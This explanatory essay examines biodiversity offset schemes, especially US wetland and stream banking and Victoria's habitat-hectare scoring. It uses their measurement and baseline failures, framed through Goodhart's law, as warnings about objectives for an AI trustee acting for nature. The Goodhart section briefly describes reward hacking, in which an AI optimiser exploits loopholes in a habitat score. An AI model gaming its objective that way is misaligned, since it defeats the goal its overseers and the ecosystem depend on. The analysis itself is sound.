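# Biodiversity offsets and nature metrics as warnings for an AI trustee's objective

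## Offsets, nature metrics and the idea of an AI trustee

A biodiversity offset is a conservation action that aims to make up for the damage a development does to nature by producing an equal, measured gain somewhere else. Governments first tried the idea in the 1970s, the United States because it was losing wetlands and Germany because it was losing attractive landscapes. In *Biodiversity offsets*, the OECD counts at least 42 countries that now require offsets in some circumstances. It puts the total at about 13,000 projects covering some 150,000 square kilometres, about the area of Bangladesh. More than nine in ten sites cover less than one square kilometre.

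Nearly all of these schemes rely on a score. Someone has to estimate how much nature a site holds before development, how much another site will gain, and whether the gain makes up for the loss. Offsets therefore provide long experience of what happens when people pursue a number instead of nature itself. That experience is relevant to a newer proposal to have an artificial intelligence (AI) agent look after the interests of animals, rivers or forests. Such an agent needs an objective, and a nature score is the most readily available one.

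### A road, a wood and a field

Suppose a government wants to build a road, and the straightest route runs through a ten-hectare wood. Under good practice, the builder follows the mitigation hierarchy, a fixed order of steps. The builder first tries to avoid the harm by routing the road around the wood. If that fails, the builder minimises the harm, perhaps by narrowing the road and felling trees outside the nesting season, and then repairs what it can on the site, for instance by replanting ground that the machinery tore up. The builder offsets only the damage that remains, by paying someone to plant trees on a field a few miles away.

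The order matters because the last step, offsetting, is the least certain. Saplings do not replace an old wood, and ecologists often do not know how to create the right habitat for rare species. In *Biodiversity offsets, their effectiveness, and their role in a Nature-Positive future*, Maron, von Hase and colleagues treat this ignorance as a strong sign that the builder should avoid the damage altogether. Yet according to the OECD, only about a quarter of the countries that enable or require offsets specify that they must come last.

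Planting the field is a restoration offset, which earns credit by creating or improving habitat. An avoided-loss offset earns credit by preventing damage that somebody assumes would otherwise happen. For example, the builder might buy a second wood that a farmer seemed likely to clear and put it under permanent legal protection. About 19% of the world's offsets rely on restoration, 20% on avoided loss and 46% on a mixture. In many places, instead of doing the work itself, the builder can buy credits from a mitigation bank, a business or agency that improves land and sells the resulting units, or pay a fee into a fund that takes over the duty.

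### No net loss compared with what?

The usual goal of an offset is no net loss, which means that measured gains at least equal measured losses. Net gain means a surplus, which English law sets at 10%. The phrase "no net loss" became popular during George H. W. Bush's 1988 presidential campaign. *The many meanings of No Net Loss in environmental policy* (Maron, Brownlie and colleagues, 2018) argues that the phrase means nothing until somebody specifies the comparison.

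An absolute goal compares nature after the project with a fixed point, usually nature as it was before. Most non-specialists probably assume the phrase means this. A relative goal compares the outcome with a counterfactual, a forecast of what would have happened to the same places without the project or the offset. Since nature is declining in much of the world, the forecast usually shows a decline, which changes the calculation a great deal.

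In the earlier example, the builder clears the ten-hectare wood and protects a second wood of equal size and quality. If the forecast is that the farmer would otherwise clear the second wood within twenty years, ten hectares will remain either way, the first wood without the project or the second with it. The scheme therefore meets its relative goal exactly, even though the district's woodland falls from twenty hectares to ten.

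Nobody in that example cheated or made a mistake. A relative goal aims only to cancel the harm that one project adds to a decline already under way. Maron and colleagues, in their later review, accept this as a valid aim, though one that is hard to manage. It suits a common habitat far better than a vanishing one. The University of Queensland (2018) warned that a relative goal can be disastrous for a species already heading for extinction. An offset can fully meet such a goal and still leave the species on that course.

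The forecast also determines how much woodland the builder must protect. Let *p* be the assumed chance that an unprotected wood would disappear. Protecting one hectare then counts as *p* hectares of gain, so a builder who destroys *L* hectares must protect *L*/*p*. For ten hectares of loss, an assumed risk of 100% means protecting ten hectares, 50% means twenty, and 5% means two hundred. If the true risk is *q*, the real gain is only *qL*/*p*. A builder who persuades the regulator that local woods run a 50% risk, when the true risk is 5%, destroys ten hectares and protects twenty, of which only one would otherwise have been lost on average. Maron and colleagues add that even when the 50% risk is real, protecting the second wood produces no gain if whoever cleared it would have had to offset that clearing too.

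Developers have the same reason to exaggerate the expected decline of the site they want to clear. The economist David Pannell explains in Pannell Discussions' *437. Environmental offsets 5. Setting the baseline* (2025) that a developer gains by claiming its site would soon have degraded anyway, because the damage it must offset then looks smaller. He also passes on a worry that if a scheme accepts a steep decline as its baseline and balances every trade against it, the scheme will eventually cause that decline.

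Additionality means that a gain would not have happened without the offset payment. The planted field lacks it if the farmer had already accepted a public grant to plant the same trees, and the protected wood lacks it if nobody was going to damage it. No one can observe what would have happened without the payment, so the best available evidence is usually the recent history of similar places that received none.

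Some governments have tried to avoid relying on a forecast. South Africa, England and Australia's Northern Territory set absolute goals, which measure gains against a fixed starting point. Under these goals, only restoration earns credit, because leaving a wood standing adds nothing to what was already there. A fixed starting point can still mislead, since a field that was already turning into scrub earns credit for growth that would have happened anyway. But it rules out the most generous accounting, of which Maron and colleagues gave an extreme example in 2018. In their example, a policy measured against business as usual, with development included in that baseline, could report a net gain because developers cleared 99 hectares of forest when they would otherwise have cleared 100.

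### Why a trade needs a proxy

Swapping a wood for a field requires measuring both on one scale. The wood contains bats, beetles, fungi and old soil, while the field will contain other things in other amounts. No single metric captures all of that, as the OECD acknowledges, so a scheme has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. A permit also needs conditions that an inspector can check quickly, which pushes schemes towards whatever is quick to observe. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, warns more generally that what is easy to measure is seldom what is important.

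The simplest proxy is area. An area-condition metric multiplies area by a rating of quality. The Australian state of Victoria uses the habitat hectare, which is hectares times a condition score between 0 and 1. Ten hectares of wood with a score of 0.8 come to 8 habitat hectares. Twenty hectares of field that improve from 0.1 to 0.5 gain 8, so the metric treats the improvement as equal to the loss of the wood, although the calculation doesn't count any bats living there. England's biodiversity unit also multiplies area by condition, with further factors for the type of habitat, its location, and the difficulty and delay of creating it. Other scores use money. An ecosystem-service value estimates the benefits people get from an ecosystem, such as clean water or protection from floods, usually per hectare per year.

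### Goodhart's law and its four forms

A proxy can describe a landscape fairly well and still fail as a target. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Keith Hoskin later paraphrased this as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

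Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways the collapse can happen. They describe a regulator who cares about a goal but can see only a metric, and so favours whatever scores above some threshold.

Regressional Goodhart comes from error in the metric. If the score equals the true value plus noise, then picking the highest scores also favours errors that raise the score. A fund that buys the ten top-scoring woods out of a thousand will probably buy some that the surveyors overrated. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this happens with every inexact metric, but the buyer can predict it and mark down high scores accordingly. If half of the variation between scores is error, a wood that scores twenty points above average is, under the usual bell-curve assumptions, about ten points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the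 theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, presents this form as the easiest of the four to overcome.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when pursuing a high score leads to cases outside the range where the score was checked against reality. Across ordinary farmland, more trees may well go with more wildlife, but the site with the most trees per hectare is a close-planted timber crop with little growing beneath it. Better surveying would not help, because the surveyors counted the trees correctly. The relationship between trees and wildlife stops holding, sometimes abruptly, and data from ordinary sites give little warning.

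In causal Goodhart, the regulator acts on something that changes the metric but not the goal, whereas the first two forms concern what the regulator selects. Fallen logs are a sign of old woodland, but a manager who trucks logs into a young plantation raises the log count without making the plantation any older. Manheim and Garrabrant use the example of a teacher who alters test scores, which raises the marks without anyone learning anything.

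Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. A landowner who knows that the offset debt depends on a meadow's condition on survey day can plough the meadow the week before to reduce the debt. The standard example, possibly a legend, is of British officials in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. Offset markets are badly exposed to this problem because the buyer wants a cheap unit, the seller wants one that is easy to produce, and neither loses money if the unit delivers no gain for biodiversity. The inflated forecasts of decline that Pannell describes are another example.

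The forms often occur together, and they matter more as more effort goes into raising the score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider them especially serious for AI for that reason. A program that compares a million land-use plans is likely to find more loopholes in a habitat score than an official with a spreadsheet, who may find one or two, and it can do so without being intended to cheat. AI researchers call the result reward hacking, which means scoring well on a system's stated objective in ways that defeat the objective's purpose.

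### A client that cannot complain

Most plans for AI agents assume a client who can respond. *The Coasean Singularity* defines such agents as autonomous systems that act on behalf of human principals. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines a personal advocate that learns its client's preferences through many conversations and updates as they change. Obadia (2026) likewise expects agents to keep adjusting to their users' preferences. If the agent makes a bad deal, the user notices.

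An AI trustee is an AI agent that acts for a party that cannot instruct or correct it. A prototype dates from August 2024, when Tehanu, a venture led by the writer Jonathan Ledgard, gave a family of mountain gorillas in Rwanda a digital identity and a wallet. According to ExplorersWeb's *Startup Uses AI to Give Animals Bank Accounts*, the money came from existing conservation funding, and the AI used it to pay local people for tasks it inferred the gorillas would want done.

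Brookings' *Interspecies money is here*, an opinion piece by supporters who want to extend the scheme to 100 species by 2030, describes services that a gorilla "requests" through its trustee, and suggests that these could include phones and sensors for collecting data. These requests are inferences made by a system that people designed, and the gorillas had no way to dispute them. The supporters themselves call for guardrails to keep trustees honest. *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning* (2026) supports this caution. In its planning exercises, AI influenced how people understood and acted on the interests of other species.

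Human guardians have the same difficulty. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, with two people to act as its human face, one from a local Māori iwi (tribe) and one nominated by the government. *Voicing rivers* (2024) asks how anyone can tell nature's interests from the representative's own under any such arrangement. *Representing Rights of Nature*, by May, Bruce and colleagues, surveyed guardianships in several countries and concluded that many are too new to judge how well they work.

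Nature is a hard client because it cannot correct its agent's instructions. A landlord who tells an agent to get the highest possible rent will soon hear about problems with the tenants and change the instruction. A wood cannot say what it needs, notice that twenty hectares of saplings were a poor exchange for it, or protest afterwards. The species in an ecosystem also have conflicting needs, since a new pond may suit the newts and drown the orchids. Manheim points out that when the members of a committee want incompatible things, there may be no metric that correlates with all their goals, and an ecosystem has many more interests to reconcile than a committee.

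An AI trustee for nature cannot rely on anyone on the client's side to catch mistakes in its written objective, so the objective matters more than it would for an agent with a human client. Falling populations, dying trees, and objections from ecologists or neighbours can show that something is wrong. But a falling population is a late signal, someone has to go out and count it, and the count is one more proxy.

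### An invalid score, a wrong baseline, a broken promise

Offsets often miss their goal, and the planted field could do so for three unrelated reasons. The score may be invalid. Every tree grows and the field reaches its 0.5 without the woodland birds ever arriving, because the score doesn't track them. The baseline may be wrong. The birds arrive, but the field was already turning into woodland by itself, so the payment achieved nothing. Or somebody may break a promise, because the builder never plants the trees or because nobody replaces them when they die in the first dry summer.

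Maron and colleagues distinguish policies that would fail even if everyone obeyed them from failures to carry a policy out. An invalid score and a wrong baseline are both faults of policy, but they are separate faults, because a regulator can measure a wood perfectly and then compare it with a wrong forecast. The remedies also differ, since a better metric does not ensure that promised trees are planted, and confirming that they were planted does not show what the field would have become without them.

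The same division applies to an AI trustee. An agent that maximises a nature score is directly exposed to the score's faults. It is exposed to the baseline problem when its objective credits it with gains against a forecast, and more so if it makes the forecast itself. It is exposed to broken promises when it pays other people for work it cannot check.

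## United States: wetland and stream credits

The United States has the world's largest and longest-running offset programme. The lower 48 states have lost more than half of their original wetlands, mostly because people drained them for farming, forestry and towns. Section 404 of the Clean Water Act of 1972 requires anyone filling a wetland or stream covered by the Act to get a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers, which shares oversight with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

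The programme's goal dates from 1988. *Voluntary Restoration* recounts that a national policy forum recommended no overall net loss of the country's remaining wetlands, "as defined by acreage and function", and that the Corps and the EPA wrote the goal into their permit policy in 1990. An official can measure acreage from an aerial photograph. Function means what a wetland does, such as storing floodwater or feeding birds, and is much harder to measure. Many of the programme's problems come from trading acreage and function against each other.

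### From permit to credit

Suppose a developer wants to fill ten acres of marsh for a warehouse. After avoiding and minimising as much damage as it can, the developer can offset the rest by restoring a wetland itself, paying into an in-lieu fee programme, or buying credits from a mitigation bank. An in-lieu fee programme is a fund run by an agency or nonprofit that pools payments and restores wetlands later. Ontario Nature's *Introduction to Wetland Offsetting* points out that this delay is a weakness, because the marsh is gone while the fund is still collecting money. A mitigation bank is supposed to restore wetlands first and then sell the resulting credits.

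Reports in 2001 and 2005 found that developers who did the work themselves got weak ecological results and broke many permit conditions. In 2008 the Corps and the EPA issued a rule that held all three kinds of provider to equivalent standards, where banks had previously faced stricter ones. The rule also made banks the preferred option and kept a preference for compensation in the same watershed. *Evaluation of Wetland Area Gains and Losses* (Inkinen, Coria and colleagues, 2023) reports that developers' own projects fell from about 60% of compensation in 2008 to 33% in 2015–2020, when banks supplied 51% and in-lieu fees 16%. By the end of 2020, 1,091 banks were selling wetland credits.

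A bank's owner signs an agreement with the regulators that sets the number of credits, the standards the site must meet, and the area where the bank can sell. Approval usually takes two to five years and full development about ten. Few investors would wait that long for income, so regulators release the credits in stages as the bank reaches agreed milestones. Holding some back gives the owner a reason to finish the work.

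How much protection this gives depends on when the credits are released. Theis and Poesch (2024), in *Mitigation bank applications for freshwater systems*, examined 47 banks that restore freshwater habitat for fish. On average, regulators released about 20% of the credits at approval, another 20% during construction, 40% in the first three years afterwards and the rest later. About 40% of the credits could therefore compensate for damage before the finished site had been monitored for a year.

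Levrel and two co-authors (2017) used interviews and data analysis to examine how Florida regulators handle the risks of banking. They judged the regulators' methods more effective than critics often assume, but could not establish whether the state's banks achieve no net loss.

### What goes into a credit

Regulators convert land into credits in three main ways. The simplest is a ratio, which sets a fixed number of acres per credit for each type of work. Theis and Poesch give the example of two acres per credit for restoring a wetland and four for enhancing, or improving, an existing one.

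Suppose the warehouse permit calls for ten credits. At those rates, a bank can earn them by turning twenty acres of drained farmland back into marsh or by clearing invasive plants from forty acres of existing marsh. Either project meets the developer's permit, but the first leaves the district with ten more acres of wetland than it had before the warehouse, and the second leaves it with ten fewer.

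Banks can also earn credits for avoided loss by preserving an existing wetland. According to Owley, a legal scholar, even the EPA acknowledges that preservation results in a net loss of wetlands. She adds that private land trusts often look after the preserved sites with little or no government oversight.

A condition method rates a site from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a healthy reference site. A function method checks whether the site does a particular job, such as whether a stream bed has gravel where fish can spawn. Measuring function properly is expensive and takes repeated visits, so regulators often rely on rapid assessments, in which a trained assessor scores a site from a short list of visible features. In Louisiana, as Lally (2024) explains, the Corps uses one such method both to estimate the damage and to set the compensation owed, so an error in the method can affect both.

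Most of these assessments were designed for natural wetlands. Burchell and Jennings (2013) tried several on 30 restored wetlands in North Carolina, partly because some had rarely been used on such sites. Dense native vegetation in an old marsh may indicate that the soil and water have been undisturbed for decades, but a new site may have it only because it was recently planted. This creates a risk of extremal Goodhart, since the score would be used outside the range where anyone had checked it.

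The geographer Morgan Robertson spent time with the technicians who do this scoring and published his findings in 2006. He argued that trade requires a nature that capital can "see", meaning one with an uncontroversial measure. The assessment methods of the time instead produced unstable data, and technicians had to improvise to turn it into something a market could use. A developer who buys ten credits doesn't see the judgement calls behind that number.

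A score based on acres and site condition can also miss the value of a wetland's location. A marsh just upstream of a town protects houses by holding back floodwater, but the same marsh downstream would not. *Spatial Selection Undermines Flood Protection in U.S. Wetland Markets*, a 2026 preprint covering 915 markets, found that wetland loss between 1985 and 2021 probably reduced flood protection. Levrel's study found that damaged and replacement wetlands in Florida seemed to be getting farther apart, which moves the benefits away from the people who lost them.

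### Real gains and a shortfall

Inkinen and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether banks create wetlands that would not otherwise exist. They used satellite and aerial images to map new wetland at 400 private banks established between 2001 and 2020. They compared these with 141 sites whose owners had applied to open a bank and then withdrew, typically because of an ownership dispute or because the design needed major changes. Both groups began with about the same share of cropland, the land most suitable for conversion. The comparison is reasonable, though owners who withdraw may differ from those who persist in ways that images don't show.

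By 2020 the withdrawn sites had gained new wetland on only about 4% of their area. Becoming a bank raised the wetland share of a site by 20 to 26 percentage points, depending on the estimation method. The researchers mapped roughly 20,000 acres of new wetland at the banks, of which some 16,000 to 19,000 would probably not have appeared otherwise. Most of the gain was therefore additional, although the 2008 rule never uses the word "additionality", as the Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Why Offsets on Public Lands is a Bad Idea* notes.

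The programme still lost wetland. The researchers compared the estimated area of new wetland behind the credits with the area that developers destroyed and offset entirely through private banks. For 2012–2020 they found an average shortfall of 893 acres a year by one method (uncertainty range 289 to 1,497) and 1,285 by another (924 to 1,645). *Evaluating the impact of biodiversity offsetting on native vegetation* (zu Ermgassen, Devenish and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier version of the study, which put the shortfall at 1,600 acres. All three figures are small compared with the 58,545 acres a year the country lost between 1986 and 1997, but the programme's stated goal is no net loss.

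This shortfall comes mainly from the exchange rate, which lets a bank make up for a lost acre without creating a new one. The new wetlands were mostly additional, and those the researchers mapped were still there in 2020, so neither a wrong baseline nor a broken promise explains most of the gap. Turning farmland into marsh means giving up crops, whereas an existing marsh usually has few other profitable uses, so banks created more wetland where farmland was cheap and improved existing wetland where it was expensive. Any agent told to earn credits at the lowest cost would do the same.

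Theis and Poesch (2022), in *Assessing conservation and mitigation banking practices and associated gains and losses*, found that banks increasingly used enhancement and preservation, which often made the replacement less equivalent to what was lost. Inkinen and colleagues calculate that doubling the credits required per lost acre would have roughly closed the gap, provided banks kept the same mix of work. Regulators could instead award more credits for creating wetland.

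A shortfall in acres does not prove that wetland function was lost. Forty acres of improved marsh might store more water and support more birds than the ten acres under the warehouse did. But nobody has shown that improvements across the whole programme are large enough to make up for the lost acres, and Inkinen and colleagues could not judge ecological quality from their images. They counted each created acre as equal to the acre it replaced, an assumption they describe as optimistic.

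### What grows in a replacement wetland

Field studies support their caution. The National Research Council's *Compensating for Wetland Losses Under the Clean Water Act* (2001) concluded that the programme was not meeting the goal of no net loss of wetland functions, despite two decades of progress. A 2012 meta-analysis by Moreno-Mateos and colleagues pooled data from 621 restored and created wetlands around the world, only some of them offsets. On average, measures of biological structure, mostly plant life, were 26% lower than in comparable natural wetlands, and measures of functions such as soil carbon storage were 23% lower.

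Averages can hide which species are missing. In *Evaluating the ability of wetland mitigation banks to replace plant species*, Tillman and Matthews (2023) compared banks with natural wetlands in Illinois, which they say researchers rarely do. In a separate talk, Tillman reported that the banks fail to replace many native plants found in natural wetlands. A bank can meet a target for native plant cover with a few hardy species, and rarer species can disappear from the district without lowering the score.

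Vegetation in wetland mitigation banks may not improve with time. *Plant communities in wetland mitigation banks* (2022) found some evidence that native species were less dominant in older banks, and otherwise no link between a bank's age and the quality of its vegetation. The usual monitoring period is only five years, so a site can pass its final inspection and then fill with invasive plants. Wetlands are also among the easier habitats to replace. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues note that offsets tend to do better in some kinds of wetland than in slow-growing woodland.

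### Fifty kilometres of credit

Streams are awkward to trade because a small project can affect a long stretch of water. Removing a dam, for example, may let fish swim far upstream again. Theis and Poesch (2024) describe how a bank that reconnects a 50-kilometre stretch could argue for credit on all 50 kilometres, even though it worked at only one point.

Ohman, Harris and Crowley explain that coastal states pioneered credits for dam removal to help fish that migrate between rivers and the sea. The states based the credits on the length of stream that the fish could use again. That length is close to what matters for a fish that needs to reach its spawning grounds. It is a much weaker measure of the insects, banks and water quality forty kilometres upstream, which may not have changed. Yet a developer who buried a living stream elsewhere can use the credit to compensate for everything lost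 there.

The checks on these banks are narrow too. Of the 47 banks in the 2024 study, 22 worked by removing barriers or reconnecting habitat. All 22 monitored water flow and whether fish were present, but fewer than a quarter considered bankside vegetation, water and soil quality, or habitat features such as spawning gravel. Regulators released nearly 90% of these banks' credits by the end of the third year after construction, including almost a quarter at approval.

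In *An influential biodiversity market may not direct investment toward habitats of national importance*, Miles, Duffus and colleagues warn that such generous credit could push banks towards dam removal where other work would suit the stream better. Practitioners have also noticed the risk. After new Corps guidance had encouraged dam removal, Singler (2019) included "too many credits" in a slide presentation's list of outstanding concerns. However, the 50-kilometre case is an illustration, and Theis and Poesch did not count how many banks received too much credit. North Carolina and New England have methods for estimating the area that actually benefits, but considerable uncertainty remains.

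### Streams built to a pattern

Other banks earn stream credits by rebuilding the channel. Kondolf (2006) described the most widely accepted approach as digging a single, stable, winding channel, on the theory that a stream with the right shape and dimensions will stay put. In North America, designers usually worked from hydrologist Dave Rosgen's classification system, which sorts streams by their form.

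Lave, Doyle and Robertson (2010), in *Privatizing stream restoration in the US*, explain why such a system would appeal to a credit market. Agencies and firms wanted science that could be taught as a standard package, cited to justify decisions and used to support the sale of credits. A channel type with set dimensions meets all three needs. An inspector can check the width of a bend with a tape measure, but finding out whether the insects have returned takes repeated sampling and may give an unclear answer. Lave and colleagues write that by 2010 private-sector science was supplying the field's most influential claims and most of its training.

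Doyle and Shields argue in *Compensatory Mitigation for Streams Under the Clean Water Act* that reshaping one stretch of a stream brings limited benefits, because land use across the whole watershed controls the stream's flow and water quality. If fertiliser runs off the fields upstream, it will still flow through the reshaped channel. Reshaping the channel to improve the water is an example of causal Goodhart, like trucking logs into a young plantation.

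The market is not solely to blame, since restorers already favoured the winding channel. Lave, Doyle and Robertson studied how the profession changed, and did not measure how much the change harmed wildlife. But a market that pays for a recognised pattern gives designers little reason to try anything else, such as a network of small channels that shifts after every flood. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues warn that simplified scores of this kind may make habitats more alike.

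### Wetlands outside the ledger

A developer owes a federal offset only where the Clean Water Act applies, and that area has shrunk. In *Sackett v. EPA* in May 2023, the Supreme Court ruled that the Act protects only wetlands with a continuous surface connection to relatively permanent bodies of water. In November 2025 the EPA and the Corps proposed a definition that would narrow the Act's reach further. States can protect wetlands that federal law leaves out, but not all states do.

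Rules for the remaining trades are also in dispute. Wetlands Watch's *No Net Loss* describes arguments in Virginia during 2025 over individual projects, updated guidance and standards. Better standards would improve the credits that developers have to buy, but they would not protect an isolated marsh that a developer can fill without a federal permit. The Corps doesn't record the loss of that marsh, so it could match every loss it does record with an equal gain while the country's wetlands continued to shrink.

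## Victoria: the habitat hectare

Most offsets in the Australian state of Victoria protect woodland that already exists, so the claimed gain depends on a forecast of what would have happened to the woodland without the offset. The gain claimed by American mitigation banks depends far less on such a forecast, because most of their new wetland would not have existed without them.

Victoria has cleared a larger share of its native vegetation than any other Australian state. *Offsetting Native Vegetation Loss on Private Land* (2022), an audit by the Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO), reports that 21% of the original cover on private land survives. In 2002 the state government adopted the Native Vegetation Framework, which aimed to reverse the long decline in native vegetation across the whole landscape and reach a net gain. People who cleared native vegetation had to offset the loss,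 and over the next few years the government set up a market where landholders could sell them credits measured in habitat hectares.

### Scoring ten hectares of woodland

*Assessing the quality of native vegetation* (Parkes, Newell and Cheal, 2003) describes the habitat hectare as a quick measure that non-botanists can use. An assessor compares a site with a benchmark, which is the average character of a mature and apparently long-undisturbed stand of the same vegetation type. Where no such stand survives, experts work out the benchmark from historical information and their knowledge of similar vegetation.

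The comparison gives a habitat score out of 100. Up to 75 points are for the site's condition and up to 25 for its surroundings. The assessor divides the score by 100 and multiplies the result by the site's area to get habitat hectares.

Suppose an assessor visits a ten-hectare patch of eucalypt woodland on a farm. Under the 2003 scoring tables, the result might look like this:

| Component | Maximum | What the assessor finds | Points |
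|---|---|---|---|
| Large trees | 10 | About half the benchmark number, in good health | 6 |
| Tree canopy | 5 | Close to the benchmark, in good health | 5 |
| Understorey | 25 | Two-thirds of the expected plant forms, most of them badly thinned | 10 |
| Lack of weeds | 15 | Weeds over 15% of the patch, a minority of them highly invasive | 9 |
| Recruitment (young trees and shrubs) | 10 | Half of the woody species regenerating well, but few species present | 3 |
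| Organic litter | 5 | About the expected amount, mostly from native plants | 5 |
| Logs | 5 | Less than half the benchmark length, few of them thick | 2 |
| Patch size | 10 | Ten hectares | 6 |
| Neighbourhood | 10 | Native vegetation on 80% of the land within 100 metres and 40% within 1 and 5 kilometres, mostly disturbed | 3 |
| Distance to core area | 5 | A large but disturbed block of bush 3 kilometres away | 1 |
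| Total | 100 | | 50 |

The patch comes to 10 × 0.50 = 5 habitat hectares, the same as five hectares of flawless woodland.

Parkes and his co-authors made the scoring bands wide so that different assessors would usually pick the same one. The drawback is that differences in points may not match differences in habitat. A patch of 9.9 hectares gets 4 points for size, while a patch of 10 hectares gets 6. Yet the farm could go from 69% to 41% of the benchmark number of large trees and keep all 6 of its points for them.

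Adding the components also lets a gain in one hide a loss in another. If the farmer reduced the weeds to less than 5% cover and removed all the highly invasive ones, the patch would gain 6 points, as many as its large trees contribute. That weeding takes a few years, but large eucalypts are often very old and can't be replaced in that time. Parkes and colleagues advised assessors to record each component separately, and the rules that Victoria introduced in 2017 set a separate offset requirement for large trees.

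The score's designers acknowledged other limits. It does not measure whether a site suits a particular species or contains rare ones. It leaves out tree hollows, which matter to wildlife, because assessors often cannot see them from the ground. A young but entirely natural stand can score lower than an older, damaged one. McCarthy, Parris and colleagues (2004), in *The habitat hectares approach to vegetation assessment*, expected the method to be more repeatable than personal judgement, but warned of considerable measurement error that varies among assessors. The Victorian Government (2004) then adjusted some details, and its 2017 rules still used that version.

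### Four kinds of gain

A developer's offset obligation is the number of habitat hectares it destroys. A landholder's credit is harder to calculate because it depends on a predicted gain. The *Native vegetation gain scoring manual* (2017), from DELWP, then the state's environment department, divides this gain into four kinds. The 2006 rules, which governed the first offsets, used the same four.

Prior management gain rewards the owner for looking after the patch since 1989, when Victoria began requiring permits for clearing. It equals 10% of the patch's current habitat score. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues describe it as an incentive to join the scheme and say it represents no ecological gain.

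Security gain is another 10% of the current score if the owner records a permanent protection agreement on the land title, or 20% if they hand the land to the state as a conservation reserve.

An owner earns maintenance gain by preventing a decline that the department predicts for the next ten years. The owner promises to keep livestock out, leave trees, logs and leaf litter in place, and stop weeds from spreading.

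Improvement gain is for making the patch better than it is now, for example by eliminating invasive weeds and controlling rabbits.

The assessor adds up the points, divides by 100 and multiplies by the area. In the example, 10% of the habitat score is 5 points, so prior management and security add 5 points each. The maintenance tables give 1.25 points for keeping the large trees, 0.5 for the canopy, 1 for the understorey, 0.3 for recruitment, 0.5 for litter and 2.4 for logs, or 5.95 in total.

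Now suppose the owner bought the farm for its birds, keeps no livestock, never gathers firewood and already controls the weeds. Under the manual, owners earn maintenance points for giving up something they are entitled to do, whether or not they were doing it. They also earn points for keeping large trees that they would already need a permit to fell. This owner earns 5 + 5 + 5.95 = 15.95 points by signing an agreement and carrying on as before. Over ten hectares, that is a gain of about 1.6 habitat hectares.

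A developer who buys the credit can clear 3.2 hectares of woodland with the same score, because 3.2 × 0.50 = 1.6. The deal reduces the woodland from 13.2 hectares to 10 and leaves those 10 in the same condition as before. This calculation omits the 2017 rules' location factor and any risk multiplier a regulator adds. Prior management and security alone would offset the clearing of two hectares. The manual allows credit for both even when the owner had already protected the land under a voluntary agreement.

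If the owner also eliminates the invasive weeds and controls rabbits and other serious threats, the tables add 13 points of improvement gain. This brings the total to about 29 points, fewer than half of which are for actual changes at the site. The total is near the top of the 10 to 30 points that DELWP considers typical.

There is a reasonable case for rewarding owners who have looked after their land. If a scheme paid only for improvement, the owners who had neglected their land most would have the most to sell. Permanent protection also binds the next owner, who might want to run cattle. If the payment were a public grant, overestimating the gain would at worst waste money, but an offset also permits somebody to clear woodland elsewhere, so an overestimate leads to a real loss of habitat.

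### Ten years of satellite data

Zu Ermgassen and colleagues tested what the first offsets achieved by examining 196 parcels of land that owners had registered between 2006 and 2008. Parcels covering 2,702 hectares already had woody vegetation on more than 95% of their area, leaving almost no room for more, so the researchers classed them as avoided-loss offsets. They classed the other parcels, covering 501 hectares, as regeneration offsets because these had gaps that trees and shrubs could fill. They used satellite data to track each parcel's woody cover every year from 2008 to 2018, roughly the period of the owners' ten-year management contracts.

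Woody cover increased on the offsets during that decade, but vegetation was recovering across Victoria after a long drought ended in 2010. A before-and-after comparison would have made the scheme look successful whether or not it had caused the increase. The researchers therefore estimated, in two ways, what would have happened on the same land without the payments.

First, they searched more than 364,000 other parcels for land that resembled each offset in rainfall, slope, soil, remoteness, existing tree cover and other physical features. Second, they compared the offsets with 202 parcels that owners registered only between 2017 and 2019. These future offsets were ordinary land for nearly the whole study period, but their owners were the sort of people who register land as offsets.

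| Type of offset | Effect compared with similar land | Effect compared with future offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided loss (2,702 ha) | None detected | None detected |
| Regeneration (501 ha) | 138 ha of extra woody cover (range 95 to 180) | 74 ha (19 to 97) |
| Regeneration, without one burnt property | 120 ha (78 to 163) | None detected (−8 to 70) |

Over the decade, woody cover rose by 0.2 percentage points on the avoided-loss offsets and 0.1 points on the future offsets, and fell by 1.3 points on the similar land. Hardly anyone was clearing this kind of woodland, with or without a contract. The 1.5-point difference between the avoided-loss offsets and the similar land is too small to separate reliably from chance. The study could have missed a small benefit, but even if the whole difference was real, it would amount to only about 40 of the 2,702 hectares.

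The regeneration offsets did better, but part of their success came from one property, which contained 12 of the early offsets and burnt in the Black Saturday bushfires of 2009. Woody plants can grow back quickly after a fire, and in the data this regrowth looks like a benefit of the offset. When the researchers removed that property, they could no longer detect a gain over the future offsets. The range was then from a loss of 8 hectares to a gain of 70, so a gain is still possible.

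The researchers found little information about the clearing that the offsets were meant to compensate for. One government document reports that 245 hectares were cleared in 2006–07. The most generous estimate of the gain from three years of offsets is 180 hectares over a decade. The comparison is rough because some of the cleared land may have been grassland, but the researchers think the policy probably did not reach its goal of net gain.

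### Owners who would have done it anyway

The estimated effect of regeneration offsets roughly halved when the researchers used future offsets as controls, even before they removed the burnt property. They suspect self-selection, meaning that people who choose to join a scheme already differ from those who don't. Interviews with Australian landholders suggest that many join conservation programmes because they care about the land. Such people may let the bush grow back without being paid. Comparing their land with a neighbour's cattle paddock would then overstate the contract's effect.

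Self-selection is a particular problem for a market because the bird-loving owner gives up nothing by signing and can profit even at a low price, while a cattle farmer would have to give up grazing. A buyer, human or AI, that looks for the cheapest credits will therefore tend to find the least additional ones first.

The evidence for self-selection is only suggestive. The future offsets were in different districts from the early ones, and on average they were smaller and started with less woodland, so physical differences might explain part of the result. Some owners of the future offsets may also have let vegetation grow because they planned to sell credits later. In that case the scheme improved the control group, and the comparison understates its benefit. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues had no data on owners' attitudes that could settle the question.

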